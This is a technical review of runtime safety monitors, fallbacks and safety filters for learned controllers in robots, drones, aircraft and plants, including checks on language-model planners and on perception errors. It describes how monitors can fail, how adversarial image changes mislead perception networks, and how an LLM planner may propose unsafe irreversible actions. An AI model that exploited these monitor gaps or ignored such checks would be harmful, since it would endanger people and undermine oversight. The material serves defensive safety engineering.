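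Phan and colleagues also tried to improve the policy. While the fallback drove the rover, the policy kept generating commands, which the rover did not carry out. The researchers used a simulator to determine what each command would have done, then retrained the policy with a penalty for the unrecoverable ones. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for an average of about 16 seconds in each.

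In separate tests without a fallback, the original policy proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the retrained policy did so in 8. The retrained policy also reached its target in 970 runs, compared with 865 for the original. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller in a warehouse whose layout changes.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes sending a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands to avoid abrupt switches. The mixture needs its own safety check. At 0.68 m and 1.6 m/s, the transport robot has to brake almost fully. An equal mixture of −2 and +1 m/s² gives only −0.5 m/s², and after one period at that rate, the robot can no longer stop in time.

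### SOTER's drones

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that builds the monitor automatically from a description of the two controllers and the safe states. The monitor looks two periods ahead instead of one, so that the fallback runs at least once before the equipment leaves the safe states. The extra period makes the rule more cautious, so at 1.6 m/s the transport robot would have to switch at 1.72 m instead of 1.15 m.

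SOTER also requires the fallback to bring the system, within a finite time, into a smaller set of states from which no command can make it unsafe during the next two periods. The monitor returns control once the system is in this set, so the advanced controller is guaranteed to get control back and keep it for at least one period.

Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a drone that patrols a city. The drone took 10 seconds to fly one short course with the advanced controller alone, but that controller could cause collisions. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds when the framework switched between the two.

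They then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96 per cent of the time, and the fallbacks prevented a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the fallback in time. The handover failed in about 31 per cent of emergencies if the 109 takeovers include these crashes, and about 24 per cent if they don't.

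The proof is still valid, but it applies only when each program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the test didn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes, but they had not tested one. The simulated city was also easier than most factories, with no wind and only stationary obstacles at known positions.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

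The best evidence from real operation comes from fighter aircraft, where the advanced controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

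In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives a newer count from the manufacturer of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The laboratory and the manufacturer both have an interest in the system's success, and neither count includes crashes it failed to prevent. Still, these rescues happened in flight, whereas most tests of fallbacks for learned policies take place in simulation.

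Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and in one study a pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead them to do so. The designers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to intervene less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Factory operators could likewise switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the line for no visible reason.

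Auto GCAS also does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot must then fly without its protection. The transport robot has no pilot, so its monitor should give control to the fallback when data are missing. This is possible because full braking doesn't depend on knowing where the pallet is.

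### The Fraunhofer IKS architecture

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* gives more detail on the robot-arm project for Hitachi. The institute started from a general list of AI risk factors, assessed which applied to the arm, and chose a countermeasure for each. The result is an "AI Safety Envelope" of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures. It is broader than a Simplex monitor with one switching rule but, like that monitor, leaves the learned component in control until something looks wrong.

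In simulation, the envelope made the arm safer but left more tasks unfinished. Fraunhofer IKS doesn't publish the rate for either, so nobody outside the project can judge whether the added safety justified the additional unfinished tasks.

In another project, Hitachi and Fraunhofer IESE tried to reduce unnecessary stops by changing the safety function during operation. Their self-driving test vehicle stopped often at a crossing where people ran into the road. When more pedestrians followed the rules, the vehicle switched to a less restrictive function and stopped less often. Hitachi says that safety was maintained but gives no figures. The weakness of this approach is that the next pedestrian may still run into the road, even if earlier ones followed the rules.

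### When stopping is dangerous

The transport robot can usually stop safely anywhere, but many machines can't. If a crane trolley moving at 1.6 m/s stops abruptly, a load hanging on a 5 m cable swings about 1.1 m past the trolley and could hit someone standing well clear of it.

For such equipment, the fallback needs a defined exit state in which the machine can safely remain, and a safe way to reach it.

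| Situation | Danger of simply stopping | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Crane with a suspended load | The load swings into people or equipment | Slow down without adding to the swing, then lower the load in a clear area |
| Reactor with a half-finished, heat-producing reaction | Heat builds up if stirring and cooling stop | Stop the feed but keep stirring and cooling |
| Robot arm holding a part clamped in a machine | The part falls if a loss of power opens the grip or the clamp | Keep both closed, then release them in a fixed order |

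Moving away can be as dangerous as stopping. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor to detect when a recovery manoeuvre would do damage, such as when one robot is physically connected to another. For the clamped part, this monitor would prevent the arm from retreating until the clamp had opened.

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) notes that plants may already have suitable exits. PackML, a standard for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, define states such as "held" and "aborted". Valves have fail positions, which they take when they lose power or air pressure. Engineers still have to check that these cover every point at which a policy might lose control. For example, a recipe may describe how to pause between two steps but not halfway through one.

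The policy's developers can't choose the exits alone. A chemist has to say how long a mixture can stand, a mechanical engineer what the clamp will hold, and a safety engineer whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator. A supervisor may also withdraw permission when nothing is wrong, for example to change the production order, and an emergency stop could then create a danger.

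The choice of fallback also determines when the monitor must switch to it. In the reactor, stopping the feed doesn't remove the reactants already inside, so the monitor must switch before they can produce more heat than the cooling system can remove. Phan and colleagues faced the same problem with a simulated insulin pump. The fallback could stop the pump but couldn't take back insulin already delivered, so the monitor had to block an excessive dose before the pump delivered it.

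Some fallbacks use up a resource, so the monitor has to switch while enough of it remains. SOTER's drone can't just stop in midair when its battery runs low, so its fallback lands it. The monitor takes the current charge and subtracts the most the drone could use over the next two periods. It switches to the fallback if the remainder might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height.

### A fallback that rarely runs

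One objection to the Simplex architecture is that it uses the fallback less often as the policy improves, so people have fewer chances to see whether the fallback still works. The robot's brakes may wear or a software update may break the handover, and nobody will notice until the robot is about to hit something. SOTER's 34 crashes show that the handover can fail even when the switching decision is right.

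If the fallback is simple enough to prove correct, the proof helps guard against programming errors. It doesn't help when a worn brake can't achieve the braking rate assumed in the proof, or when the computer runs the program too late.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with a check during operation. The policy keeps control only while the system has a backup plan that has passed this check. If the fallback fails to produce a new plan, the equipment can follow the last one that passed, much as a predictive safety filter does. Checking plans during operation also allows a more capable fallback, such as a neural network that nobody could verify beforehand. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture is safe and use it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even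 though the neural networks occasionally output unsafe commands. The check still relies on a model of the equipment, so it would miss the worn brake too.

Periodic tests can find such faults. Suppose a hidden fault disables the fallback once every ten years on average. With a yearly test, the fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the fallback is unavailable about 5 per cent of the time. A weekly test reduces this to about 0.1 per cent. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing the policy's permission at random points and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved exit. This tests the whole handover, including at awkward moments an engineer might not think to choose. The tests should start in simulation or with a dummy load, since a wrong exit could do serious damage.

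Plants can also use the fallback controller for routine operation if it can do the job. During the BCOOLER trials, the existing rule-based controller ran the cooling every other day, so any fault in it would have been noticed quickly. A plant that ran its fallback one day a week would lose about a seventh of the energy savings from the learned controller.

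## When the check depends on learned perception

Both a safety filter and a monitor that switches to a fallback need the robot's distance from the pallet. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the estimate can be wrong, and a checker with correct logic can then approve an action that ends in a collision.

### A correct check with a wrong distance

Suppose the camera network reports that the pallet is 1.0 m away when it is 0.9 m away. At 1.6 m/s, the exact safety filter permits an acceleration of 0.22 m/s². One period later, the robot is 0.58 m from the pallet, moving at 1.64 m/s, and needs 0.68 m to stop. Even if the next reading is correct and the robot brakes fully, it hits the pallet at 0.63 m/s.

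Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calls this a silent failure, because the software keeps running and nothing reports a fault. Or, who heads the company STATE16, describes a stricter test. The checker works out the set U of all states that fit the sensor evidence, and it authorises an action a only if the constraint holds in every one of them:

max c(a, s) ≤ 0, over all states s in U

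The constraint c is positive when it is violated. The example in Or's paper is also a warehouse robot on its way to a pallet. At 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop, including the distance it travels while reacting and a margin. Because its view is obstructed, it can rely on only 0.8 m of clearance, so the checker has to block or change the command.

For the transport robot, the worst state in U is the one with the shortest distance. If the reading may be too high by e metres, the filter's condition becomes

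u ≤ −9 + √(85 − 100e)

| Possible error in the distance | Highest safe command |
|---|---|
| 0 m | +0.22 m/s² |
| 0.05 m | −0.06 m/s² |
| 0.10 m | −0.34 m/s² |
| 0.20 m | −0.94 m/s² |
| 0.36 m | −2.00 m/s² (full braking) |

An uncertainty of 0.1 m is enough to turn gentle acceleration into braking. Above 0.36 m, no command passes the test, because even full braking might come too late. Errors in several measurements add up. If the robot might also be driving 0.1 m/s faster than estimated, the limit for an error of 0.1 m drops from −0.34 to −0.90 m/s².

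The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate value of e. Engineers can find e for a laser range finder in its data sheet, but they have to establish it themselves for a camera network.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract lists the readings that a perception system may return in each true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it for a set R of states that the controlled system must not leave. The contract M assigns a set of readings to each state x, and it has to meet two conditions:

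1. For every state in R and every environment the contract covers, the actual reading is in M(x).
2. The system stays in R even if the perception system returns any reading in M(x) at any time.

For the transport robot, R could be the states from which it can still stop, and M could allow any reading within 0.1 m of the true distance. The ordinary safety filter then fails the second condition, for example when a pallet is 0.9 m away but the reading is 1.0 m. A filter that subtracts 0.1 m from every reading meets the condition, because the distance it uses is never greater than the true one. If no command passes the check at the reduced distance, the filter brakes fully, which is safe from every state in R.

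The contract lets engineers test the camera network against M without a model of the robot, and prove the robot safe against M without images. After retraining the network, they only have to repeat the tests.

During operation, the controller has the reading but not the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore trains a model that maps each reading to a bound on its error, which the controller uses to compensate. The bound can vary between readings, so a robot close to a pallet doesn't have to brake for the larger error expected at a distance.

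The second condition can be proved mathematically, but the evidence for the first usually comes from data. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) built contracts for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Their algorithm uses both the data and the safety requirement to refine the contract, and identifies the conditions under which the proof holds. It also found conditions that could make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

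A contract tested under bright hall lights doesn't cover a hall in which half the lamps have failed. The proof still holds when consecutive frames have similar errors, because it already allows for the worst permitted reading in every period. But such errors weaken the tests, since 10,000 frames from one afternoon all share that afternoon's light. A rare object missing from the data, such as a pallet wrapped in dark plastic, can violate the first condition without warning.

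### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound with a stated probability. The engineer collects n new cases that played no part in training, measures the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The error in the next case is then at or below this bound with a probability of at least 1 − α.

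Suppose engineers record the largest amount by which the network overstated the distance in each of 19 approaches to a pallet. The four largest values are 0.07, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.14 m. For 90 per cent, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest value, 0.10 m. The largest overstatement in a 20th approach is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18.

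For 95 per cent, the bound is the largest value, 0.14 m, and the filter has to brake at 0.57 m/s² instead of 0.34. For 99 per cent, k would be 20, but there are only 19 values. The method needs at least 99 approaches for that level, and almost a million for a failure rate of one in a million.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a shield in a simulation of a small robot that uses a camera to follow a taxiway. The perception network outputs a set of possible positions and headings that contains the true position and heading with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every position and heading in the set.

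The guarantee relies on exchangeability. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains this to mean that the calibration cases and the new ones follow the same distribution and that their order doesn't matter. If the 19 approaches all took place by day, the bound may not hold at night. Retraining the policy can also invalidate the bound, since a robot that drives faster or approaches from a different angle produces different images.

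The example uses one value per approach because consecutive frames are not exchangeable with frames from a new approach. Nineteen frames from a single approach cover less than four seconds and show one pallet in one light, so they provide little more information than one measurement. Using one value per approach also makes the 90 per cent apply to the whole approach, so the risk doesn't build up from frame to frame as it does from step to step with a probabilistic shield.

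Even when the assumption holds, the bound can fail consistently for a rare type of object, because the probability is an average over all cases. Suppose one pallet in 50 has dark wrapping, and the network always places it half a metre too far away. The bound could then hold in 98 per cent of approaches, well above the guaranteed 90, and still fail for every dark pallet. Engineers can calibrate a separate bound for dark pallets, but only if they know dark wrapping is a problem and have enough examples.

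### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag when the camera network is operating outside the conditions it was trained on. A common design compares numerical features of the current image with those of the training images and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The alarm indicates that any earlier bound on the distance error may no longer apply, but it doesn't estimate the error.

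The method assumes that images which cause large errors also look unfamiliar to the detector. Dimmed lighting often changes the features, but the network may still handle it well, in which case the alarm stops the robot unnecessarily. A rare object can also cause a large error without triggering the alarm. If a pallet in dark plastic looks like an empty aisle to the camera, the detector treats the image as familiar even though the distance estimate is wrong.

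The threshold is also hard to choose. If the detector wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000, the robot would have about 144 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Waiting for five flagged frames in a row would remove many of them, but frames are not independent, so a harmless reflection could easily last that long. Waiting is also dangerous because the example robot has 0.36 m to spare and, at a constant 1.6 m/s, covers that distance in just over 0.2 s. The alarm therefore has to come almost as soon as the first bad frame appears.

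### Verifying a controller together with its camera

Ordinary neural-network verification can't cover every image a camera might produce, so researchers replace the camera with another network that generates the image for a given state. The image generator, the perception network and the controller together form one function from state to command, which a verifier can analyse.

TaxiNet is the best-known test case. A camera on an aircraft's wing photographs the runway, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple rule uses both estimates to steer. The images are only 8 by 16 pixels. In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures from a flight simulator and divided the starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. The verified system stayed on the runway from most starting conditions.

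*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies a newer version to a problem much like the robot's approach. A car travelling at up to 30 m/s has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle up to 60 m away. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The paper divides the starting states into 10,000 cells.

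| Simulated camera | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe start found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier verifier (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the 3,464 failures were probably unavoidable whatever the networks did, because the car cannot stop from about 32 per cent of the starting states even at its maximum braking of 7.93 m/s². Of the unresolved colour cells, 1,822 were still waiting for analysis.

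The colour version also has a better camera model. The image generators in earlier work varied their pictures with random numbers that had no physical meaning, so it was unclear which conditions a proof covered. Akinwande and colleagues instead use physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The proof allows these quantities to take any value in their ranges at every step, so unlike conformal prediction, it already covers a run of equally bad frames.

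The proofs take a lot of computing time. The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours on a fast graphics processor, or about six weeks on a single one, and retraining the perception network would require a new proof. Using a network simple enough to verify quickly also reduces accuracy. The colour results use a simple perception network with an average distance error of 0.38 m. A larger one, based on attention (the mechanism in transformers), has an error of only 0.17 m, but the verifier proved 10 cells for it in the time it took to prove 120 for the simple one. An average error of 0.38 m may be harmless to a car with a long way to go, but it is more than the transport robot could tolerate in the example state.

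Akinwande and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only for the simulated camera. They trained and tested their model on simulated frames, and there is no proof that it matches a real camera. If the model can't generate the effect of a scratch on the lens or an unusual obstacle, the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Manipulated images

An attacker can interfere with what the sensors measure without changing the planner's instructions. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) tested this on TaxiNet in simulation. Small, deliberate changes to the images shifted the network's estimates enough to send an aircraft without a filter off the runway.

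At every step during operation, their filter runs a neural-network verifier to compute the range of estimates the network could have produced from any image within a set limit of the one received. The filter widens this range by the network's ordinary error to get a box of possible states. If the steering command is safe for the worst state in the box, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, it sends the command with the best outcome for the worst state.

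With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 trajectories that were consistent with the manipulated images, and all stayed on the runway. The calculation took about 0.03 s per step, which is short enough for the transport robot's control period, although a network that reads larger images would need longer.

At one point in the test, the box extended beyond the edge of the runway, so the filter could not show that the aircraft was still on the runway. The filter commanded the hardest possible turn away from the edge, which was safe because the same turn helped at every position in the box. The proof relies on such a command always existing near the limits. Braking is such a command for a pallet straight ahead, because it is the right response at any distance. But if a robot might be too close to a shelf on its left or to one on its right,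 no steering command helps in both cases.

In another simulation, vehicles estimated their positions from measured distances to four landmarks. When the measurements were manipulated, a standard filter that relied on these estimates let some vehicles leave the permitted area, while GUARDIAN kept them all inside. The manipulation had less effect when the landmarks formed a square than when most of them lay near one diagonal, so a plant can make its vehicles less vulnerable to it by placing landmarks well.

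Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier filters that allow for measurement error, on a simple one-variable system. The filter that assumed a fixed maximum error was needlessly cautious where readings were reliable. A version that adjusted its margin was less cautious but broke the safety limit. When the possible error doubled, the third filter sometimes found no solution, while GUARDIAN kept the system safe. The test shows clearly how the designs differ, but one system, chosen by GUARDIAN's own developers, is not enough to rank them.

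The guarantee also holds only if the manipulation stays within a known limit. If someone covers the lens or replaces the whole image, the true state may lie outside the box, leaving the filter as vulnerable as any other.

### A safety theorem for any planner

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that appears to remove the problem of untrusted planners. In its simulation, a rover maintains equipment on the Moon, with a language model as its planner. Some of the rover's actions are irreversible. For example, removing a module from a switched-on unit permanently damages the connector.

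The executor that runs the planner's proposals keeps the rover's record of facts, each marked true, false or undecided. Only measurements can change this record, so the language model's output cannot mark a fact as true. A reversible action may go ahead unless one of its preconditions is marked false, because a wrong guess only wastes time. An irreversible action must wait until measurements have confirmed every precondition.

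The proof starts from a correct record, which every truthful measurement keeps correct. If an irreversible action requires a precondition to be true in the record, that precondition is then true in the world. This holds for any planner, including one that invents facts or ignores its instructions. The proof also assumes that actions change only what the model of the task says they change, and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action.

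The measured results fit the theorem. With truthful sensing, the rule allowed no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials, while a rule that accepted undecided preconditions allowed one in about 7 per cent of trials. In 58 runs with a detailed physics simulation, the executor held back all 23 irreversible actions that had an undecided precondition. The language model proposed 19 of these in normal operation, and the researchers inserted the other four.

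Under the theorem, safety depends on the sensors rather than the planner, and the sensors were sometimes wrong. In the detailed runs, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72 per cent) disagreed with the simulator. The rate was 0.57 per cent for reading serial plates and 4.69 per cent for a camera check of whether the gripper held something. When Huang and colleagues deliberately added errors to the simplified trials, they found no hazardous actions at error rates of up to 2 per cent, two in 1,000 trials at 5 per cent, and four in 1,000 at 10 per cent.

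This tolerance is encouraging, but zero failures in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. More importantly, the added errors were independent. Two independent readings, each with an error rate of 0.72 per cent, would both be wrong about once in 19,000 cases, but a shadow across the serial plate that spoils one reading will probably spoil the next. Huang and colleagues list low-angle shadows and correlated obstructions among the conditions they have yet to test.

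The rover's evidence rules can return "unverified" when the camera has no clear view, which would be useful in any plant. This happened in 22 per cent of judgements about whether the rover had placed an object correctly. When the rules did give a definite answer about an action, it was wrong in only 0.26 per cent of cases. The rover can look again if the first view is unclear, but the transport robot has to brake before it can do so. The theorem covers the preconditions of separate actions, not how fast a robot should approach a pallet.

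### When the constraint itself is learned

Some safety conditions, such as a cable being about to snag or a gripper holding a part badly, are hard to measure, and engineers would need a special detector for each. Kapoor and colleagues propose a monitor that uses reference images instead. A pretrained network turns the reference images and the current image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for similar scenes. The condition counts as true if the distance between the current image's embedding and the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold. Temporal logic then combines such conditions over time.

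In one example, the rule is that the gripper must not grasp an object. The reference images show an open gripper, and the monitor raises an alarm when a frame's distance from them exceeds 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the alarm comes in the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped the object. Kapoor and colleagues report strong agreement with monitors that had access to the true state.

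The drawback is that the network, the reference images and the threshold together now define what counts as a violation. In the braking condition, a margin of 0.02 means two centimetres. In an embedding, the same margin has no unit, so we can't tell whether it leaves enough room to stop. A thin cable across an aisle may hardly change the embedding, while a harmless shadow may change it a lot. Conformal prediction can help to set the threshold, but it relies on the exchangeability assumption.

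A filter needs more learned parts than a monitor because it has to predict the effects of commands. In latent-space reachability, one network predicts the next embedding for each command and another labels embeddings as failures. An algorithm then looks for embeddings from which failure is unavoidable, much as a shield does with states. Rober and colleagues name the method as a possible extension of GUARDIAN. The method could cover hazards that nobody can write as a formula, such as spilling a liquid, but its result applies only to the predicted embeddings. If the prediction is wrong, the filter fails just as one with the wrong braking rate does. The error is harder to correct because it can't be traced to a single number.

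### Independent sensors and shared causes of failure

An error in the camera network matters less if another sensor can catch it. The robot's safety laser scanner calculates distances from the time its light pulses take to return. It uses no trained network, so an unusual image doesn't affect its measurements. But many scanners measure in a single plane close to the floor and can miss a load that sticks out above that plane.

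Two sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a scanner each miss a pallet once in 1,000 approaches. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million approaches. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as steam, a power fault or a knock to a shared mounting, both miss it about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Adding a second camera that uses the same network may help very little, because a network with the same learned errors processes both images.

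External cameras at least add a different viewpoint. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page describes using them to manage mobile robots around blind corners and high racks, where a robot's own sensors cannot see. The cameras are part of Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software that NVIDIA announced on 22 June 2026. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that Agility Robotics, a humanoid robot maker, was the first user of Halos.

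In the version NVIDIA describes in detail, a learned system tracks people and vehicles in the camera images. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, blocked cameras and lost connections. A separate program on isolated safety hardware then decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off ("mute") its onboard safety functions.

Muting safety functions lets vehicles work close to objects that would otherwise make them slow down or stop. Autonomous forklifts loading a trailer often slow sharply or stop because their onboard sensors treat the walls and cargo as obstacles. Similarly, the transport robot has to drive closer to the pallet than a fixed protected zone would allow. In NVIDIA's example, the system mutes the forklift's safety functions only while the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area. If a worker enters, or if the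 monitor detects dimmed lights or steam in front of a lens, the onboard functions come back on.

This is the right response when the monitor notices a fault. But while the onboard functions are off, the cameras, normally a second layer of protection, are the only way to detect a worker. If the learned system misses a worker in a clear, familiar image, neither the monitor nor the forklift's own sensors will react. NVIDIA reports that the certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, but it does not publish how often the example system misses workers.

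Safety also depends on how the system combines its cameras. NVIDIA's software merges events from several views and passes them on only when confidence is high. This rule is sensible for declaring an area empty, but it could delay or suppress the warning that a worker has entered when only one camera has a clear view. Developers can customise this logic, and the safer setting lets any single camera restore the forklift's protection but requires all of them to agree before muting it.

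## The delay between approval and action

Even with perfect sensors, a checker approves a command for the state it has just measured, but the command takes effect later. A learned model may need a second to compute its proposal, which may then wait in a queue or for an operator's confirmation before the network delivers it. The plant keeps changing during this time, so an approval that was correct when the checker issued it can be wrong by the time the motor responds.

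A checker can approve "hold speed" for the transport robot when it is 1.0 m from an obstacle and moving at 1.6 m/s, because the robot could still brake after one period and stop with 0.04 m to spare. If the command takes effect 0.3 s late, the robot has already covered 0.48 m. Only 0.52 m remains and braking takes 0.64 m, so even full braking from that moment ends in a collision at about 0.7 m/s. The approval is valid only for delays of up to 0.025 s, the time the robot takes to cover the spare 0.04 m.

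A checker can allow for a known delay by predicting the state at the moment the command takes effect. With a constant delay of 0.3 s, the robot must receive the brake command while it is still at least 1.12 m from the pallet. The checker can easily predict the robot's motion from its speed, but it cannot predict when an operator will press a pause button.

### Restarting a paused conveyor

In the main example of D'Agati and colleagues, a language-model planner at an assembly station decides to restart a conveyor. Before the command arrives, the operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart could now set machinery moving next to the operator. (*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the same gap between check and use in software agents.)

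D'Agati and colleagues attach three conditions to each command:

- The freshness window limits the age of the decision when the command first reaches the checker.
- The deadline limits its age when the checker releases the command to the equipment.
- The preconditions list what the planner assumed, here that the line is running and the gripper is open.

The XAIR software checks the command on arrival and again just before releasing it. In tests where the researchers paused the line before release, checking only a command's age failed to block any outdated restarts, because a command can be wrong after only a few milliseconds. Checking the preconditions as well blocked all of them. This depends on the planner declaring the right preconditions, so XAIR also lets the plant operator make some of them mandatory.

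Freshness windows can also be too short. When the network delay exceeded the window, XAIR refused valid commands.

### Why a copy of the state leaves a gap

The PLC holds the authoritative line state, and XAIR reads a copy from a central store. The times in this example are invented, but events in this order cause the problem.

| Time | Line state in the PLC | Copy in the store | Restart command |
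|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Running | Running | XAIR checks the copy and releases the command |
| 3 ms | Paused | Running | On its way |
| 6 ms | Paused | Running | Reaches the PLC and starts the conveyor |
| 8 ms | Paused | Paused | Too late to stop it |

A faster check shortens this gap but can't close it, because an operator's pause still takes time to show up in the store, and an approved command still takes time to reach the PLC. Locking the store doesn't help either, since the pause changes the PLC before it changes the store.

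The PLC can close the gap by testing the line state and starting the conveyor within one scan, which leaves no time for the state to change in between. D'Agati and colleagues tested two ways to do this. A local interlock starts the conveyor only if the line is running in that scan. A version-conditional command relies on a counter that the PLC increments whenever the line state changes. If the counter was at 41 when XAIR checked the command, the PLC executes the command only if the counter is still at 41.

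The interlock and the version-conditional command give different results when the operator pauses the line and then resumes it. The line is running again, so the interlock allows the old command. With a version-conditional command, the PLC rejects it because the counter has advanced to 43. Rejection is the cautious choice because the operator may have moved parts or opened a guard during the pause, and the planner has no information about those changes.

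### Test results

The main tests used an emulated controller with a 10 ms scan. Each program ran in its own container on one server, with an artificial network delay. The researchers paused the line up to 200 ms after submitting each restart command. In a second set of trials, they also resumed it shortly afterwards.

| Final check | Line paused: conveyor started during the pause | Line paused and resumed: started during the pause | Line paused and resumed: started after the pause |
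|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in the store only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Local interlock in the PLC scan | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The controller still executed every valid command. A variant in which the store checked the command and recorded its approval in one indivisible step failed in 569 of 1,100 trials, no better than the ordinary check.

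The failure rate of about 52 per cent is a poor guide to a real plant, because it depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line. The length of the gap is more useful. The check of the copy missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 ms after submission. On a local Wi-Fi network, it missed at least half of those that came 20 to 40 ms after submission, and on a wide-area connection, at least half of those from 160 ms up to 200 ms, the longest delay tested. The zeros follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues point out, so they confirm only that the software works as intended.

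A smaller test used OpenPLC, a software PLC, also with a 10 ms cycle. About one in six unconditional commands acted on a paused line. With either check inside the scan, none of 180 commands did, although this small sample is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.1 per cent.

Neither controller had wired sensors or motors, and in the OpenPLC test "starting the conveyor" meant changing a number in a register. The OpenPLC program's version counter returned to zero after about 327 s or a restart, so a very old command could in principle match a reused number. D'Agati and colleagues do not claim certified safety, and they leave force limits and emergency stops to the safety-rated layer. A PLC can protect only the state it owns. If a command depends on the current order in the manufacturing execution system, the PLC has only a copy of that order, and the gap between approval and action remains.

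A stop command should be released even if it is late, because refusing it could be dangerous. XAIR releases a planner's or supervisor's stop however old it is, and cancels earlier commands to the same machine. Without this cancellation, XAIR released an earlier restart command after the stop in 238 of 330 trials, but with it, XAIR never did so.

### How often a version check refuses valid commands

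A version check also refuses valid commands if the version changes for a harmless reason. If relevant updates arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and Δ is the time between the two readings of the version, the probability of a false refusal is

P = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

With 100 updates a second and a gap of 5 ms, λΔ is 0.5 and P is 39 per cent. With one update a minute, P is below 0.01 per cent. (If updates arrive at regular intervals, the probability is simply λΔ, or 50 per cent in the first case.)

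The designer controls λ by choosing which changes advance the version. In the main test setup, using a single version for the whole plant caused 12 per cent of valid commands to be refused at 20 updates a second and 64 per cent at 100, even though none of the updates affected those commands. No valid commands were refused when the version covered only the values that the command depended on.

That narrower version fails for signals that change quickly. D'Agati and colleagues replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig, with commands that required the pressure to stay below a limit. The pressure never reached the limit, but its value changed constantly, and the check refused 37 per cent of the commands. The check refused none when the version advanced only if "pressure below the limit" became true or false.

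This last method requires the store to re-evaluate conditions at every update. With 10,000 registered conditions, the store processed only 5 to 11 updates a second, depending on how it organised the data. Updates that arrive faster than this form a backlog, which makes the copy even older, so designers should keep the list of conditions short.

The formula was accurate to within 7 percentage points on most test systems and 13 on small embedded computers, where it mostly predicted too few refusals. This is accurate enough to compare designs before building one.

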